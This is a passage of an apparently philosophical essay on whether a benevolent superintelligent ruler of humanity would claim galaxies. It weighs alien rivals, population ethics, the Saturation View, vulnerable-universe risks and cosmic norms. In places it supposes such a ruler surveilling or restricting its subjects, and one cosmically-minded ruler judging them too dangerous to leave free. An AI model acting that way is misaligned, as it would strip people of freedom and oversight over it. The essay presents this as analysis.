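gain from claiming = V(us) − p × V(them)

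Suppose the steward would produce 100 units of value, and p is 0.8.

| What the others would do | V(them) | Gain with no rivals (p = 0) | Gain with rivals (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support lives nearly as good | 90 | 100 | 28 |
| Produce nothing of value | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Create more suffering than happiness | −50 | 100 | 140 |

Rivals weaken the argument for expansion if they would create good lives themselves. A steward that cares about all possible beings should be fairly content to see those lives in another civilization's galaxies, so it has less to gain from taking the galaxies for itself. Rivals increase that gain only when the steward expects them to do harm.

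That third case matters most for a ruler that sees no value in using the stars. If it claimed a galaxy and left it untouched, V(us) would be zero, but the gain would still be 40 because the claim would have prevented the harm. Such a ruler could therefore have a strong reason to occupy space it had no wish to fill. If it expected neighbors with good values, it would do better to leave the galaxy to them.

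The formula leaves out the resources needed for the launches, the danger of war, and anything the steward might owe the aliens.

Estimates of V(them) are mostly guesswork. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* proposes a "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis", on which a civilization descended from humanity would produce about as much value as others. This starts from the principle that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence otherwise. That may be sensible for people who don't know what their descendants will want, but it's a poor assumption for a steward that knows its own aims. Some rivals might have indifferent rulers. If half the rivals would produce 90 units and the other half nothing, V(them) would average 45 and the gain would be 64.

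### How much would others take?

The best-known figure for p is 84%, from Maxime Riché's *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* (2025). Riché estimated what share of the space within reach of a human-descended civilization would go to others if that civilization never existed. He measured the areas on a graph from Tristan Cook's 2022 simulations and found that about 16% of the resources would go unclaimed, leaving 84% for others. A more conservative 2019 analysis by Finnveden put the unclaimed share at 36%, which gives 64% for p.

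Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, so they are not ordinary probabilities. Under this theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of you, your choice is evidence about what all of them choose, so you should count the effects of their choices along with your own. Universes where civilizations are common contain more of these copies, so the calculation gives more weight to universes where somebody else would take what we leave.

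Causal decision theory counts only what your own action causes. It gives the most weight to universes in which we are alone, because our descendants could claim the most there. On this basis, Riché finds it mostly incorrect that others would take most of our share. They would probably recover less than 50% of it on Cook's model and less than 1% on Finnveden's.

A steward could therefore reasonably use a p anywhere from less than 0.01 to 0.84, depending on its decision theory and which model it trusted. If rivals would produce 90 units of value, the steward's gain from claiming a galaxy would fall from 99 units to about 24 as p rose across that range. The gain stays positive, so the choice of p affects how much the steward should be willing to give up or risk for a galaxy more than whether it should want one.

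Riché also considers the stars that would burn out before the resources reached their next owner. He guesses that this loss would lower the 84% to about 79%, but he calls the inputs speculative.

### Motives that need no wish for growth

Even without rivals, a steward devoted only to the people it already rules might want a presence elsewhere. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once a civilization has industry in space that can maintain and extend itself, insuring against disaster by sending probes to other stars takes few resources. The probes could carry genomes, embryos, cultural archives and manufacturing instructions, so a disaster at home would not destroy everything.

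This argument supports only a small amount of expansion. If each settlement had an independent 10% chance of being wiped out over some period, the chance of losing all three of three settlements would be one in a thousand, and the chance of losing all ten of ten would be one in ten billion. Beyond that, more settlements add almost no protection. They also don't protect against a disaster that spreads at the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues mention one, a collapse of the vacuum into a different state, which a civilization might trigger itself. If any settlement could cause that, each additional one would increase the danger.

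A defensive buffer could require much more space. An outpost ten million light years away could warn the home system ten million years before a fleet travelling at half the speed of light arrived. Against a fleet at 99% of light speed, the warning time would shrink to about 100,000 years. To defend against the fastest attackers, a steward would need outposts far enough away to give it time to respond, or strong enough to stop the attackers there.

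Fear of attack can also be a reason to hide. The economist Wim Naudé draws on both the "dark forest" hypothesis, that civilizations stay silent because any stranger might destroy them, and what he calls a Galactic Colonization Imperative. He recommends that humanity keep its economy growing until it can build artificial general intelligence and expand into the galaxy. Someone who took both ideas seriously would want to expand in ways that others find hard to detect.

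Rivals could also affect how a ruler that doesn't care about people behaves. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that a superintelligence expecting to meet other civilizations might keep its makers alive to show that it is stable and predictable. If so, the prospect of rivals would give an indifferent ruler a reason both to expand and to treat people tolerably, as a steward would.

The steward's nearest potential rivals are the people it rules. Olson imagines a society that opposes all cosmic expansion and persuades everyone to agree for a thousand years. The view then briefly falls out of favor and someone releases one self-replicating probe, which has the same effect on the cosmos as if no one had ever opposed expansion. He concludes that people who want to keep the universe untouched must send their own probes to keep others out, much like Armstrong and Sandberg's police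 probes.

A ruling superintelligence is in a better position than Olson's campaigners, since it can enforce a ban on launches. But its control would have to hold for as long as anyone under its rule could build a probe, and a single failure could be irreversible. It would have to watch everyone closely enough to notice a device whose working part might weigh 30 grams. A benevolent ruler might prefer to place guardians around other stars and let people at home live with less surveillance.

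Timing matters far more with rivals at home than with aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury project would yield most of its material in its last few years, so two groups that started a few years apart could differ enormously in power for a while, and the leader might use that time to stop the other. A steward unsure of its control at home would therefore have reason to act within years.

The same reasoning should worry the ruler's subjects. Olson points out that once a group has launched its probes, it has an incentive to prevent every later launch, because a faster probe could overtake its own. He describes such a group weighing the welfare of one planet against the future of millions of galaxies. A ruler that cared only about cosmic outcomes might decide that its subjects were too dangerous to leave free.

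### Objections to the grabby model

The argument about home-grown factions doesn't depend on aliens, but the rest of the case does, and several astrophysicists doubt that grabby aliens exist. Robin Hanson responds to two of them in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*.

David Kipping objects that nobody knows whether life had to pass any hard steps. He suggests that intelligence may be more or less inevitable on a planet like Earth after a few billion years. He also thinks that M dwarfs, which are small red stars, may be unable to host creatures like us. That would remove most of the long-lived planets from the calculation, and with them most of the puzzle about why we appeared so early. He prefers the view that aggressively expanding civilizations don't arise.

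Hanson replies that the observable universe contains around 10²⁴ stars. If intelligence is nearly inevitable on planets like ours, it should have appeared in a huge number of places. Since we see none of them, the chance that any given one becomes visible from afar must be extraordinarily small. He finds that hard to believe, because rough engineering studies suggest that interstellar travel is possible and the pressures to expand seem obvious to him. He also considers it bad news for humanity's future.

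The reply shows that Kipping's position has a drawback, though it may be smaller than Hanson suggests. Civilizations could fail to expand because they die out or because they don't want to. If benevolent superintelligences usually take control and usually prefer to stay small, a low rate of expansion would be good news. The rate would still have to be very low, since a single civilization that did expand could fill millions of galaxies.

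Both sides are guessing about small stars. Hanson accepts that these stars pose problems such as flares and lost atmospheres, but he argues that planets covered by oceans would escape most of them. Hanson and colleagues add in their 2021 paper that removing the puzzle requires excluding small stars almost entirely, not just assuming they are less hospitable.

Kipping's third complaint is that no experiment could refute the claim that aliens travel close to the speed of light. Avi Loeb objects that such travel would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answers that people will learn how fast probes can go by designing and flying them. He says promising designs for 15% of light speed already exist, and that the high speed in the model was inferred from data, not assumed.

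The empty sky implies fast expansion only if one already accepts that grabby civilizations are common and easy to see. If engineers found that no probe could exceed 20% of light speed, the empty sky would be strong evidence against common, visible aliens. Loeb's objection therefore threatens the whole model if he is right about the physics. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest that energy is a minor problem, but they too regard braking and dust as serious weaknesses.

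Another objection uses anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist where and when we do. If an expanding civilization populated just one planet in each of 100,000 galaxies, its later inhabitants would vastly outnumber the people of its home world. Someone who reasons as if they were randomly chosen from all observers who ever live should then expect to live in such a civilization. We apparently don't, which seems to be evidence that civilizations don't commonly expand and fill their territory with people.

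If this argument works, it counts especially against stewards that expand to create good lives. A steward that filled galaxies with unconscious machines would add no observers, so it would be no surprise that we live outside its territory. But the argument depends on treating ourselves as a random sample from a group that includes people in the far future and perhaps digital minds, and philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate. A rival approach, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to theories on which more observers like us exist. Hanson and colleagues note that this favors worlds with many quiet civilizations for every grabby one.

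### Expansion that is hard to see

Hanson and colleagues' model assumes that we would notice grabby territory, but they also consider the possibility that alien-held space looks only subtly different from unclaimed space. In that case, we could not infer from the empty sky how fast the aliens travel, and astronomers might find long circular arcs where the borders of alien territories cross the sky.

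Ivliev goes further, arguing that advanced civilizations would normally expand quietly. He describes a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the sunlight that falls on one square kilometer near Earth in nine hours. A civilization could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, their number could reach between a million and a billion within a few million years. Even at 1% of light speed, a probe could cross the whole Galaxy in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

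He expects a prudent AI to strictly control copying, because runaway replicators would endanger their maker too. Such an AI would build small machines, archives and modest mining operations instead of wrapping stars in solar collectors.

Ivliev argues that because quiet expansion takes so few resources, even one old civilization with the necessary industry should have left machines near the Sun. Nobody has found any, so he thinks such civilizations probably never arose in the part of the Galaxy from which they could have reached us.

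His two claims are in tension, because the better these machines are at staying inconspicuous, the less we learn from not having found one. Every search so far would have missed a 10-kilogram object on an asteroid. His argument is therefore weak against civilizations that only leave a machine to watch each system, though it is stronger against those that process a noticeable amount of material there.

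If civilizations expanded quietly and let new life develop, their expansion would also fail to explain why humanity appeared so early, because it would set no deadline for new civilizations to arise. We could then already be living in another civilization's territory. A steward on Earth would have to consider that the galaxies it was about to claim might have owners who had chosen not to use them.

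### What the silent sky says about benevolent rulers elsewhere

If a benevolent superintelligence had arisen in the Milky Way 100 million years ago and expanded visibly, even slow probes would have reached every part of the galaxy by now. Either none arose here that long ago, or one did but stayed near home or hid its presence.

Rulers who stay home also look rare in our neighborhood if the grabby model is right. Assuming six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect our galaxy to have ever had even one other civilization only if more than 10,000 civilizations never become grabby for each one that does. To expect one that is active now and lasts a million years, the ratio must exceed ten million. A stable superintelligence might last far longer, which would lower the required ratio toward 10,000. Loeb took the lower figure to mean that humanity's chance of becoming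 grabby is below 1 in 10,000. Hanson replied that if the Milky Way has never had another civilization, the figure is an upper limit on the ratio, so humanity's chance could be much higher.

We can learn less from the sky about more distant regions. We cannot see a fast-expanding civilization until shortly before it arrives, so benevolent civilizations may already hold millions of galaxies whose altered light has not reached us.

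An empty sky doesn't by itself show that benevolent rulers prefer to stay small. Suppose we would expect to see N of their territories if they all expanded visibly. If they arise independently, the chance of seeing none would then be e⁻ᴺ. When N is 5, that chance is below 1%, so an empty sky would be strong evidence that they don't expand visibly. When N is 0.01, the chance is 99%, so an empty sky is about equally likely whether they expand or not. Nobody knows N, because nobody knows how often civilizations arise or end up under a benevolent ruler. The same calculation applies to indifferent rulers, so the empty sky is no evidence that one kind of ruler expands more readily than the other.

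## The case that a benevolent ruler would stay small

A steward could care deeply about people and still leave nearly all of the universe alone. It might see nothing wrong with not creating new people, think that value approaches a ceiling long before every star is in use, or expect distant settlements to do more harm than good. Each of these reasons allows some expansion, and under certain assumptions a great deal.

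### No duty to create happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up a common attitude to having children: we should make people happy, but we have no similar reason to make happy people. Someone who could have a happy child does nothing wrong by staying childless, but someone who knows that any child of theirs would live in agony has a strong reason not to have one. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the procreation asymmetry.

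Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, distinguishes two versions of the procreation asymmetry. The normative version holds that the misery of a future life is a strong reason not to create it, but the happiness of a future life is no reason to create it. The evaluative version holds that a miserable life makes the world worse, but a happy life does not make it better. A steward that accepts either version can reject the argument from astronomical waste. On the evaluative version, an unused star is no loss. On the normative version alone, it might be a loss, but the steward has no moral reason to prevent it.

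The philosopher John Broome argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years but admitted that he still found it attractive. He also noticed that we rely on it when we judge public policy. Making a road safer saves people who will have descendants, and the descendants' combined well-being will usually be far greater than that of the people saved. Yet nobody counts it when deciding whether to improve the road.

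The asymmetry is hard to defend. If we have reason to benefit people by saving their lives, a defender must explain why we have no reason to benefit people by creating them. A defender must also explain why a possible person's misery counts against creating them if a possible person's happiness doesn't count in favor. Frick points out that a general rule against harming, stronger than any rule in favor of helping, would not explain the asymmetry. Such a rule might explain why harm matters more than benefit, but not why creating a happy person seems to matter so much less than giving an existing person a similar benefit.

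The main difficulty is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a woman who has decided to have a child will have either a moderately happy child or a different, very happy one, depending on when she conceives. She gives up nothing by choosing the second. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to choose the happier child. But the moderately happy child would have no complaint, since that child would otherwise never have existed. If the happiness of possible people gives us no reason to create them, it is hard to see why the other child's greater happiness should matter.

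A ruler would face this problem all the time. Gottlieb (2023) observes in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that any action with a significant effect on the long run changes who is born and how many people exist. A ruler that cared only about people who would exist regardless of its actions could let conditions on Earth decline over several centuries. The people who suffered would never have been born without the decline, and most of them would still have lives worth living.

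Earlier attempts to limit moral concern to certain people fail in other ways too. If only people alive now count, it isn't wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly. If only people who will actually live at some point count, whether a choice is wrong can depend on whether it is made. Suppose someone must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Whichever one they create, only that person's interests count, which makes the choice wrong and means that creating the other would have been right.

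Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to solve both problems by comparing procreation with promising. We have a reason to keep any promise we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. We can avoid breaking a promise equally well by keeping it or by never making it. Frick argues that our reasons to give people well-being similarly depend on those people existing, so we go against those reasons if we create someone with a miserable life, but not if we create nobody. To deal with the woman's choice, he adds a requirement that someone who is going to create a person, and can choose whom, should choose the one who would have the better life.

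A steward that followed Frick would have no reason to fill a new planet with people. But if it allowed a settlement, it would have to make that settlement a good one.

Critics doubt that the comparison proves as much as Frick wants. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than earlier ones but still dispute it. *Against Conditional Beneficence* says it is widely regarded as the best defense, but argues that it conflates two ideas of what it means to have a reason to promote a state of affairs. Aaron (2022) rejects Frick's central inference, that because we help people for their own sakes, we have no reason to create happy people. Aaron hasn't given up on the asymmetry, and in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023) he offers his own explanation of both puzzles.

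The asymmetry may also forbid too much. If misery counts against creating a population and happiness counts for nothing, then even one miserable life in a billion would make it a mistake to create a galaxy of splendid lives. The same reasoning would rule out having children on Earth. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, avoids this by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that merely permit it. On his view, the happiness of possible people never requires us to create them, but it can justify creating them despite the risk that some will suffer. A steward with this view would be permitted either to expand or to stay at home.

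Frick defends ordinary procreation differently. He weighs the burden that a ban would place on would-be parents against the complaint of a child born to a wretched life, discounted by how unlikely such a life is. The parents' burden is certain and large, so it outweighs the discounted complaint. This defense is much weaker when the steward itself decides to populate a galaxy. If it refrained, no parents would give anything up, so no comparable burden would outweigh the complaints of those whose lives went badly.

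### How far the asymmetry lets a ruler go

People who accept the asymmetry have to explain why human extinction would be so bad. If additional happy lives add no value, it doesn't seem to matter whether humanity ends in a thousand years or a billion. The philosopher James Lenman accepts this conclusion. He argues that a larger human population at any one time is no better than a smaller one, and sees no reason why more generations should be better than fewer. Gregory Kavka makes the same comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks that God would have reason to create two happy planets instead of one, and that we therefore have reason to want more happy generations.

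Frick rejects both positions. He finds Lenman's conclusion so counterintuitive that it would count heavily against the asymmetry if the asymmetry implied it. He appeals to humanity's final value, its value for its own sake, which he argues gives us reason to want humanity to last but no reason to want it to be more numerous.

If he is right, a steward has reason to preserve humanity beyond the life of the Sun. This would justify only a little expansion. Some small stars will far outlast the Sun, so a handful of star systems would provide a very long future and protection against local disasters.

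The limit holds only if new lives count for nothing. Gottlieb, following the philosopher Nick Beckstead, finds it more plausible that they count for something, though less than improving the lives of people who already exist. Suppose a steward gave a new happy life one millionth of the weight of an equal benefit to an existing person. Bostrom's lower estimate for the Virgo Supercluster is 10²³ people. Creating them would still matter as much as benefiting 10¹⁷ existing people, more than ten million times Earth's present population. A steward merely inclined toward Narveson's slogan could therefore have almost as strong a reason to expand as one that holds the total view.

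Even if existing people had no use for more resources themselves, they might want children. At a growth rate of 1% a year, ten billion people would reach the 20 quintillion that Newberry thinks the solar system could support in about 2,150 years. The steward would then have to limit births or find more room. Ten trillion more stars would allow only another 3,000 years of growth at that rate, and the probes would need tens of millions of years to reach most of them. A steward that let people have as many children as they liked would therefore have to limit births eventually, whether or not it expanded.

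### When more galaxies add little

A steward might agree that new happy lives improve the world and still think that later ones improve it less. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling that no number of lives can pass. A simple formula with this property is

V = N / (N + k)

where N is the number of galaxies filled with good lives, and k is the number at which value reaches half of its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the formula gives these results:

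| k, in galaxies | Value of the first million | Added by the second million | Value of all 20 billion in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 0.00005% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.05% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million | 50% | 16.7% | 99.995% |
| 20 billion | 0.005% | 0.005% | 50% |

If k, the number of galaxies at which value reaches half its maximum, is 1,000, the second million galaxies add about one two-thousandth as much value as the first million, but if k is 20 billion, they add almost exactly as much. A bound on a steward's values therefore makes it modest only if the halfway point comes early, and we can predict very little about how far it would expand from the bound alone.

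Bounded views appeal to people partly because of how they treat gambles. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A steward that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two. With k at 1, a bounded steward would value the certain galaxy at 50% of the ceiling and the gamble at about 1%. Without a bound, a steward might also accept near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of an immense future. The people it rules have an obvious interest in it refusing such bets.

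### The Saturation View

*The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research nonprofit Forethought, offers a reason why value might have a ceiling. It begins with what it calls the monoculture problem. If digital minds are possible, a future civilization could find the kind of mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources and copy it endlessly. Under nearly every leading theory of population ethics, this would be the best use of those resources, but MacAskill finds it impoverished. In his example, a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything people have yet experienced never happens, because the civilization forever repeats a different moment that is slightly better.

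MacAskill accepts that part of our intuition in favor of variety comes from its effects, such as new discoveries, and from wanting to hedge because we are unsure what is good. But he thinks that most people offered an extremely long life would choose a range of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If variety is good within a life, he argues, it may also be good across lives.

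In the theory, every possible type of experience is a point in a landscape, with similar types close together. A good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it, but each area can only get so bright. The value of the world is the total brightness, minus a similar total for bad experiences. Near-copies of an experience add less and less because they light an area that is already bright.

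A simplified model has nine cells arranged in a square. Experiences that are barely good or barely bad belong in the central cell and add welfare only there. Any other experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all neighboring cells. A cell that receives welfare x is worth x/(x + 1), which is the earlier formula with k equal to 1. Suppose the first experience has a welfare of 6 and belongs in the middle of the top row. It gives one unit to each of six cells, so the world is worth 3. An identical second experience raises the value to 4, and a third raises it to 4.5. If the second experience belonged in the middle of the bottom row instead, the two experiences would be worth 5. Copies of a single type are never worth more than 6 in total, however many there are, while a varied population can approach 9.

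The same structure avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Barely good experiences can add only a small amount of value in total, so no number of them can equal a varied population of excellent ones.

Forethought suggests that a steward with this theory would not stop once it had created a good range of lives. In the full theory, each experience lights only a tiny area of the landscape, so the landscape would need at least 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) cells. Value may also rise almost in proportion to the number of copies of an experience until that number is enormous. In one illustrative case in the draft, it takes 10³⁶ copies to bring one type of experience more than halfway to its limit.

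On those figures, lighting the whole landscape to half its brightness would take about 10⁶⁰ experiences. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10³⁸ digital minds. At one experience per second each, they would produce about 3 × 10⁵⁴ experiences in a billion years, about 300,000 times too few. A steward that believed these numbers would want more than the supercluster. If one copy of each type of experience were enough, the 10²⁵ minds that Bostrom places around a single star would produce them all in a tenth of a second. The theory is compatible with either requirement, so a steward could cite it to justify almost any amount of expansion.

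Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the whole approach. In a later reply to a reader, the institute said it doesn't object to arguing for a vision of the future, only to writing one's preferences into a formula and then presenting the result as a derivation. MacAskill openly says that he chose parts of the structure because they give attractive results, so this is a fair criticism of where the results come from. It doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it means the formula provides little independent evidence for them.

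A more serious problem concerns suffering. If badness also has a limit, a world that already contains a great deal of one kind of suffering becomes hardly any worse when more of it is added. The theory could then recommend adding a vast amount of such suffering for the sake of one barely good life. MacAskill calls the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. Removing the limit on badness solves that problem, but the steward would then devote itself to preventing the worst outcomes, however unlikely they were.

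### Why a bounded view can still favor a large claim

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most bounded views, on which value has an upper limit, either require expansion anyway or make the future very hard to get right. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, other civilizations have probably already contributed far more than humanity ever could. Humanity's share would then cover only a short stretch of the curve relating resources to value. If the curve is smooth, that stretch is nearly straight, so the second million galaxies would add almost as much value as the first. Both amounts might be tiny, so a steward with other commitments could decide that neither was worth breaking a promise for, but it would have no reason to stop after the first million.

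The steward will stay small only if it puts a low limit on the value of the difference it makes itself. If it counts good and bad separately, with a limit on each, then oddly even a very low failure rate can make expanding worse than staying at home. Suppose each limit is 1, and one star system is enough to reach half of either. A steward that fills only the solar system with good lives scores 0.5. If it fills a million systems and one goes bad, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad 0.5, so the total is still about 0.5. If two go bad, the total falls to 0.33. Expanding is therefore better only if the steward can keep failures below one in a million.

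Even this steward has a use for distant resources as a reserve. Additional galaxies are worth almost nothing to it as places to live, so it loses little by holding them back. If its home is worth half the ceiling and has a 1% chance of destruction, backups that removed the danger would add 0.5% of the ceiling, ten times the gain from the second million galaxies when k is 1,000. A few settlements would provide most of this protection, but the defensive buffers described earlier could require much more space.

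A steward might also be unsure whether value has a limit. Forethought illustrates this with a ruler that divides its confidence equally among three views. A pleasant civilization confined to the solar system is worth 80% of the best possible future on two of them, but only 0.01% on the third, which puts no limit on value. The average is about 53%, so the ruler could gain nearly half the possible value by expanding. This average treats the best future as equally important on all three views, a choice Forethought stresses is arbitrary. A different common scale could make the unbounded view count for almost everything or almost nothing.

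### Suffering and war among the stars

Another argument for restraint is that expansion would do harm. Gottlieb lists several writers who think settlement could produce suffering on an astronomical scale, including Brian Tomasik, Émile Torres and Daniel Deudney. Magnus Vinding has raised the same worry. This argument is especially persuasive to people who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

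How much more it matters sets a limit on acceptable failure. Suppose a share f of the people in new settlements would be as miserable as the others were happy, and the steward gives misery w times as much weight as happiness. Expansion improves the world only if

f < 1 / (1 + w)

With equal weights, up to half the lives could be miserable. If misery counts a hundred times as much, the limit is just under 1%, and if it counts a million times as much, the limit is about one in a million. The limit doesn't depend on the number of settlements, so a steward that expected to exceed it would think each additional settlement made things worse, while one that expected to stay below it would keep expanding.

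The best reply is that a steward chooses what its settlements contain. It could build power stations and telescopes with no minds in them, so the only suffering there would come from mistakes or from machines that escaped its control. Staying home also does nothing to reduce suffering elsewhere, including in civilizations that treat their own inhabitants badly. A steward devoted to reducing suffering might expand as far as any other, but would create few new minds.

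Torres makes a more specific argument about war, in which settlers live in fear of one another. He draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler live in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because nobody can feel safe. For Torres, this permanent anxiety would be a great harm in itself. Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) raises similar concerns about conflict involving settlements within the solar system.

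Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, describes a peaceful alternative, a society of digital minds from a Greg Egan novel. Its members copy themselves easily and explore the galaxy in many different ways. They have no genes to pass on and face no threatening environment, so they have little to fight over. Ćirković accepts that differing goals and ideologies can cause conflict even without inherited aggression, but he denies that conflict must lead to violence, and he puts the burden of proof on those who think it would.

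He also argues that if diversity leads to war, a rigid and repressive regime would be justified on Earth too, since people there will also grow apart. The same applies to a steward that keeps humanity on one planet. It would remove the danger Torres describes only if it also stopped people from diverging at home and from ever building a probe, so they would lose freedom in exchange for safety.

Ćirković's case against staying on Earth is less relevant. He cites a traditional estimate that the chance of extinction from an asteroid is about one in 100 million per year. At that rate, humanity's chance of avoiding such an impact for a billion years would be around one in 20,000. But a superintelligence could presumably deflect asteroids, which requires machines in the solar system but no settlements beyond it.

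Hobbes's own remedy for war was a common authority, which a steward would supply by placing a copy of itself in every settlement. In September 2026, Forethought published a similar proposal, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, for superintelligent surveillance to prevent "galactic anarchy". A steward could expand as far as it could keep such watchmen reliable.

### One mistake that reaches every star

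More settlements usually make a civilization safer, because a disaster in one place leaves the others unharmed. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers disasters for which more settlements mean less safety. One is vacuum decay, the collapse of the vacuum mentioned earlier, which a very high-energy experiment might set off. Others include hostile self-replicating spacecraft, ideas so contagious and harmful that they ruin any civilization that learns them, and weapons that use faster-than-light travel. Nobody knows whether most of these are possible. The author's estimate of the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies between 20% and 70%, depending on the day.

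The essay quotes Ord's explanation of why numbers matter here. If a galaxy has 100 billion settled systems, then it goes through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk in every century. If each system independently has a chance p of causing the disaster in a given century, then the chance that at least one of n systems does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a trillion, a civilization with one star system could expect to last a trillion centuries. With 100 billion systems, it would have about a 10% chance of being destroyed each century and a 63% chance over a thousand years. A civilization of that size would need a p of around one in 10¹⁹ to have a 90% chance of surviving a billion years.

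According to the essay, the danger comes from many actors who are powerful and independent of one another, and removing any one of these features would reduce it. A civilization could cap the resources each group controls below what it would need to cause a disaster, although somebody would have to enforce the cap. It could let people live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. It could also send out machines that harvest energy or generate happy experiences, without allowing any independent actor beyond the home system. The essay dismisses staying home altogether because of the value humanity would give up.

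A steward is unusually well placed to use these remedies. If every settlement ran the same software, and that software would never attempt a dangerous experiment, the settlements would not be independent and the formula would not apply. Copying errors would still be a risk. If each copy had a one-in-a-trillion chance of acquiring different aims, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of 100 billion copies did. The steward would also rely on a single judgment about which experiments are safe, so a mistake in that judgment would affect every settlement.

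The argument for restraint is weaker still if other civilizations exist. If aliens could set off vacuum decay, staying at home would give humans only limited protection, since decay that began close enough would reach them too. Restraint would make sense mainly if humanity were alone or if other civilizations were already holding back.

### What a steward might owe to others

Expansion could harm settlers, and it could also lead a steward to take what belongs to someone else or break rules that older civilizations observe. Bostrom calls the most powerful of these possible others the "cosmic host", the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of superintelligences, galaxy-spanning civilizations, the operators of a simulation in which we live, or a god.

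Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists. The universe may be infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains many advanced civilizations, even if none is near us. Some physical theories also predict other universes. And if we live in a simulation, somebody must be running it. Even if the host's members never meet, they could develop cosmic norms by reaching similar conclusions about how to behave, or by adjusting their choices to what they expect others to choose.

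Bostrom offers several reasons to respect these norms. Following them may be prudent if the host can affect our interests, and it may also be morally right. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it may still have a moral reason not to. A guest has a similar reason to follow the rules of the house, even if they seem odd. Bostrom also asks why humans, with their particular evolutionary history, should consider themselves better judges of morality than beings who know far more about everything else.

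Bostrom concludes that we should want any superintelligence we build to be a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates and doesn't press its own claims too hard. The norms might allow it some resources for its own purposes, but it could not decide for itself how large a share was fair. He suggests that being determined to maximize one's own goals may itself be wrong. He also thinks the host might prefer newcomers whose goals need only limited resources, since they would be easier to live with.

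This restraint differs from the others in that a steward might believe filling a galaxy would be wonderful and still hold back because the galaxy was not its to fill. But the argument doesn't show that the host wants restraint. The host might want someone to protect life in regions it can't reach, or to put resources there to good use. Bostrom himself argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence soon, because one that respected cosmic norms would extend the host's influence into our region.

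Discussion of the idea in 2026 has focused on how many assumptions it needs. Advanced civilizations must exist and be able to coordinate, some of them must care about what happens far away, their preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. If each of these five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. The moral status of the norms is also uncertain. A rule that survives only because the strongest party can enforce it is a form of domination. Weaker parties may be wise to obey it, but they don't have the moral reasons that come from a shared agreement.

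A steward could respect other civilizations without settling these questions. It could refuse to take any inhabited system and keep some distance from those that might become inhabited. Simple life would restrict it less. Gottlieb holds that only beings capable of consciousness have welfare, and he assumes that microbes are not conscious, so on his view they have no welfare to lose. There may still be scientific reasons to leave them undisturbed. Even if the steward avoided every planet with life, it could still take all the lifeless systems, and nobody knows how common those are.

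### What each view permits

| View | Does the steward expand? | How far? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict procreation asymmetry | A little | A handful of star systems | To help humanity last |
| New lives count, but only slightly | Yes | Possibly as far as it can | To create good lives |
| Low limit on the value it can add | A little | Home and some backups, perhaps a buffer | Insurance |
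| Saturation View | Yes, if saturation comes late | From one star to beyond the supercluster | Variety of good experiences |
| Priority for preventing suffering | Only to prevent suffering | Wherever it could prevent suffering | Protection, with few new minds |
| Fear of war between settlements | Only under common control | As far as its watchmen stay reliable | Any use that creates no rivals |
| Vulnerable universe | Yes, without independent actors | As far as its copies stay reliable | Energy or happy experiences |
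| Respect for cosmic norms | If the norms allow it | Within its fair share | Its own aims and those of others |

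## The case for claiming resources and leaving their use undecided

A steward may not know which of these views is right. Or it may think the choice isn't its to make, because it acts for people who have not yet decided what they want the stars for. In either case it could secure the resources, or at least the option of taking them, and put off any irreversible use.

If a steward leaves a star alone and later decides that was a mistake, it can usually correct it. It could wait a thousand years and still settle people there, but it couldn't easily restore the star's planets after turning them into computers. Suppose a galaxy has two possible uses. The first is worth 100 units if one theory of value is true and nothing if another is, and the second is the reverse. A steward that finds the theories equally likely and chooses now can expect 50 units. If study would lead it to the true theory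 nine times out of ten, it can expect 90 units from waiting, minus whatever the delay destroys. It should wait unless the delay would destroy more than about 44% of the galaxy's value.

### What a delay costs

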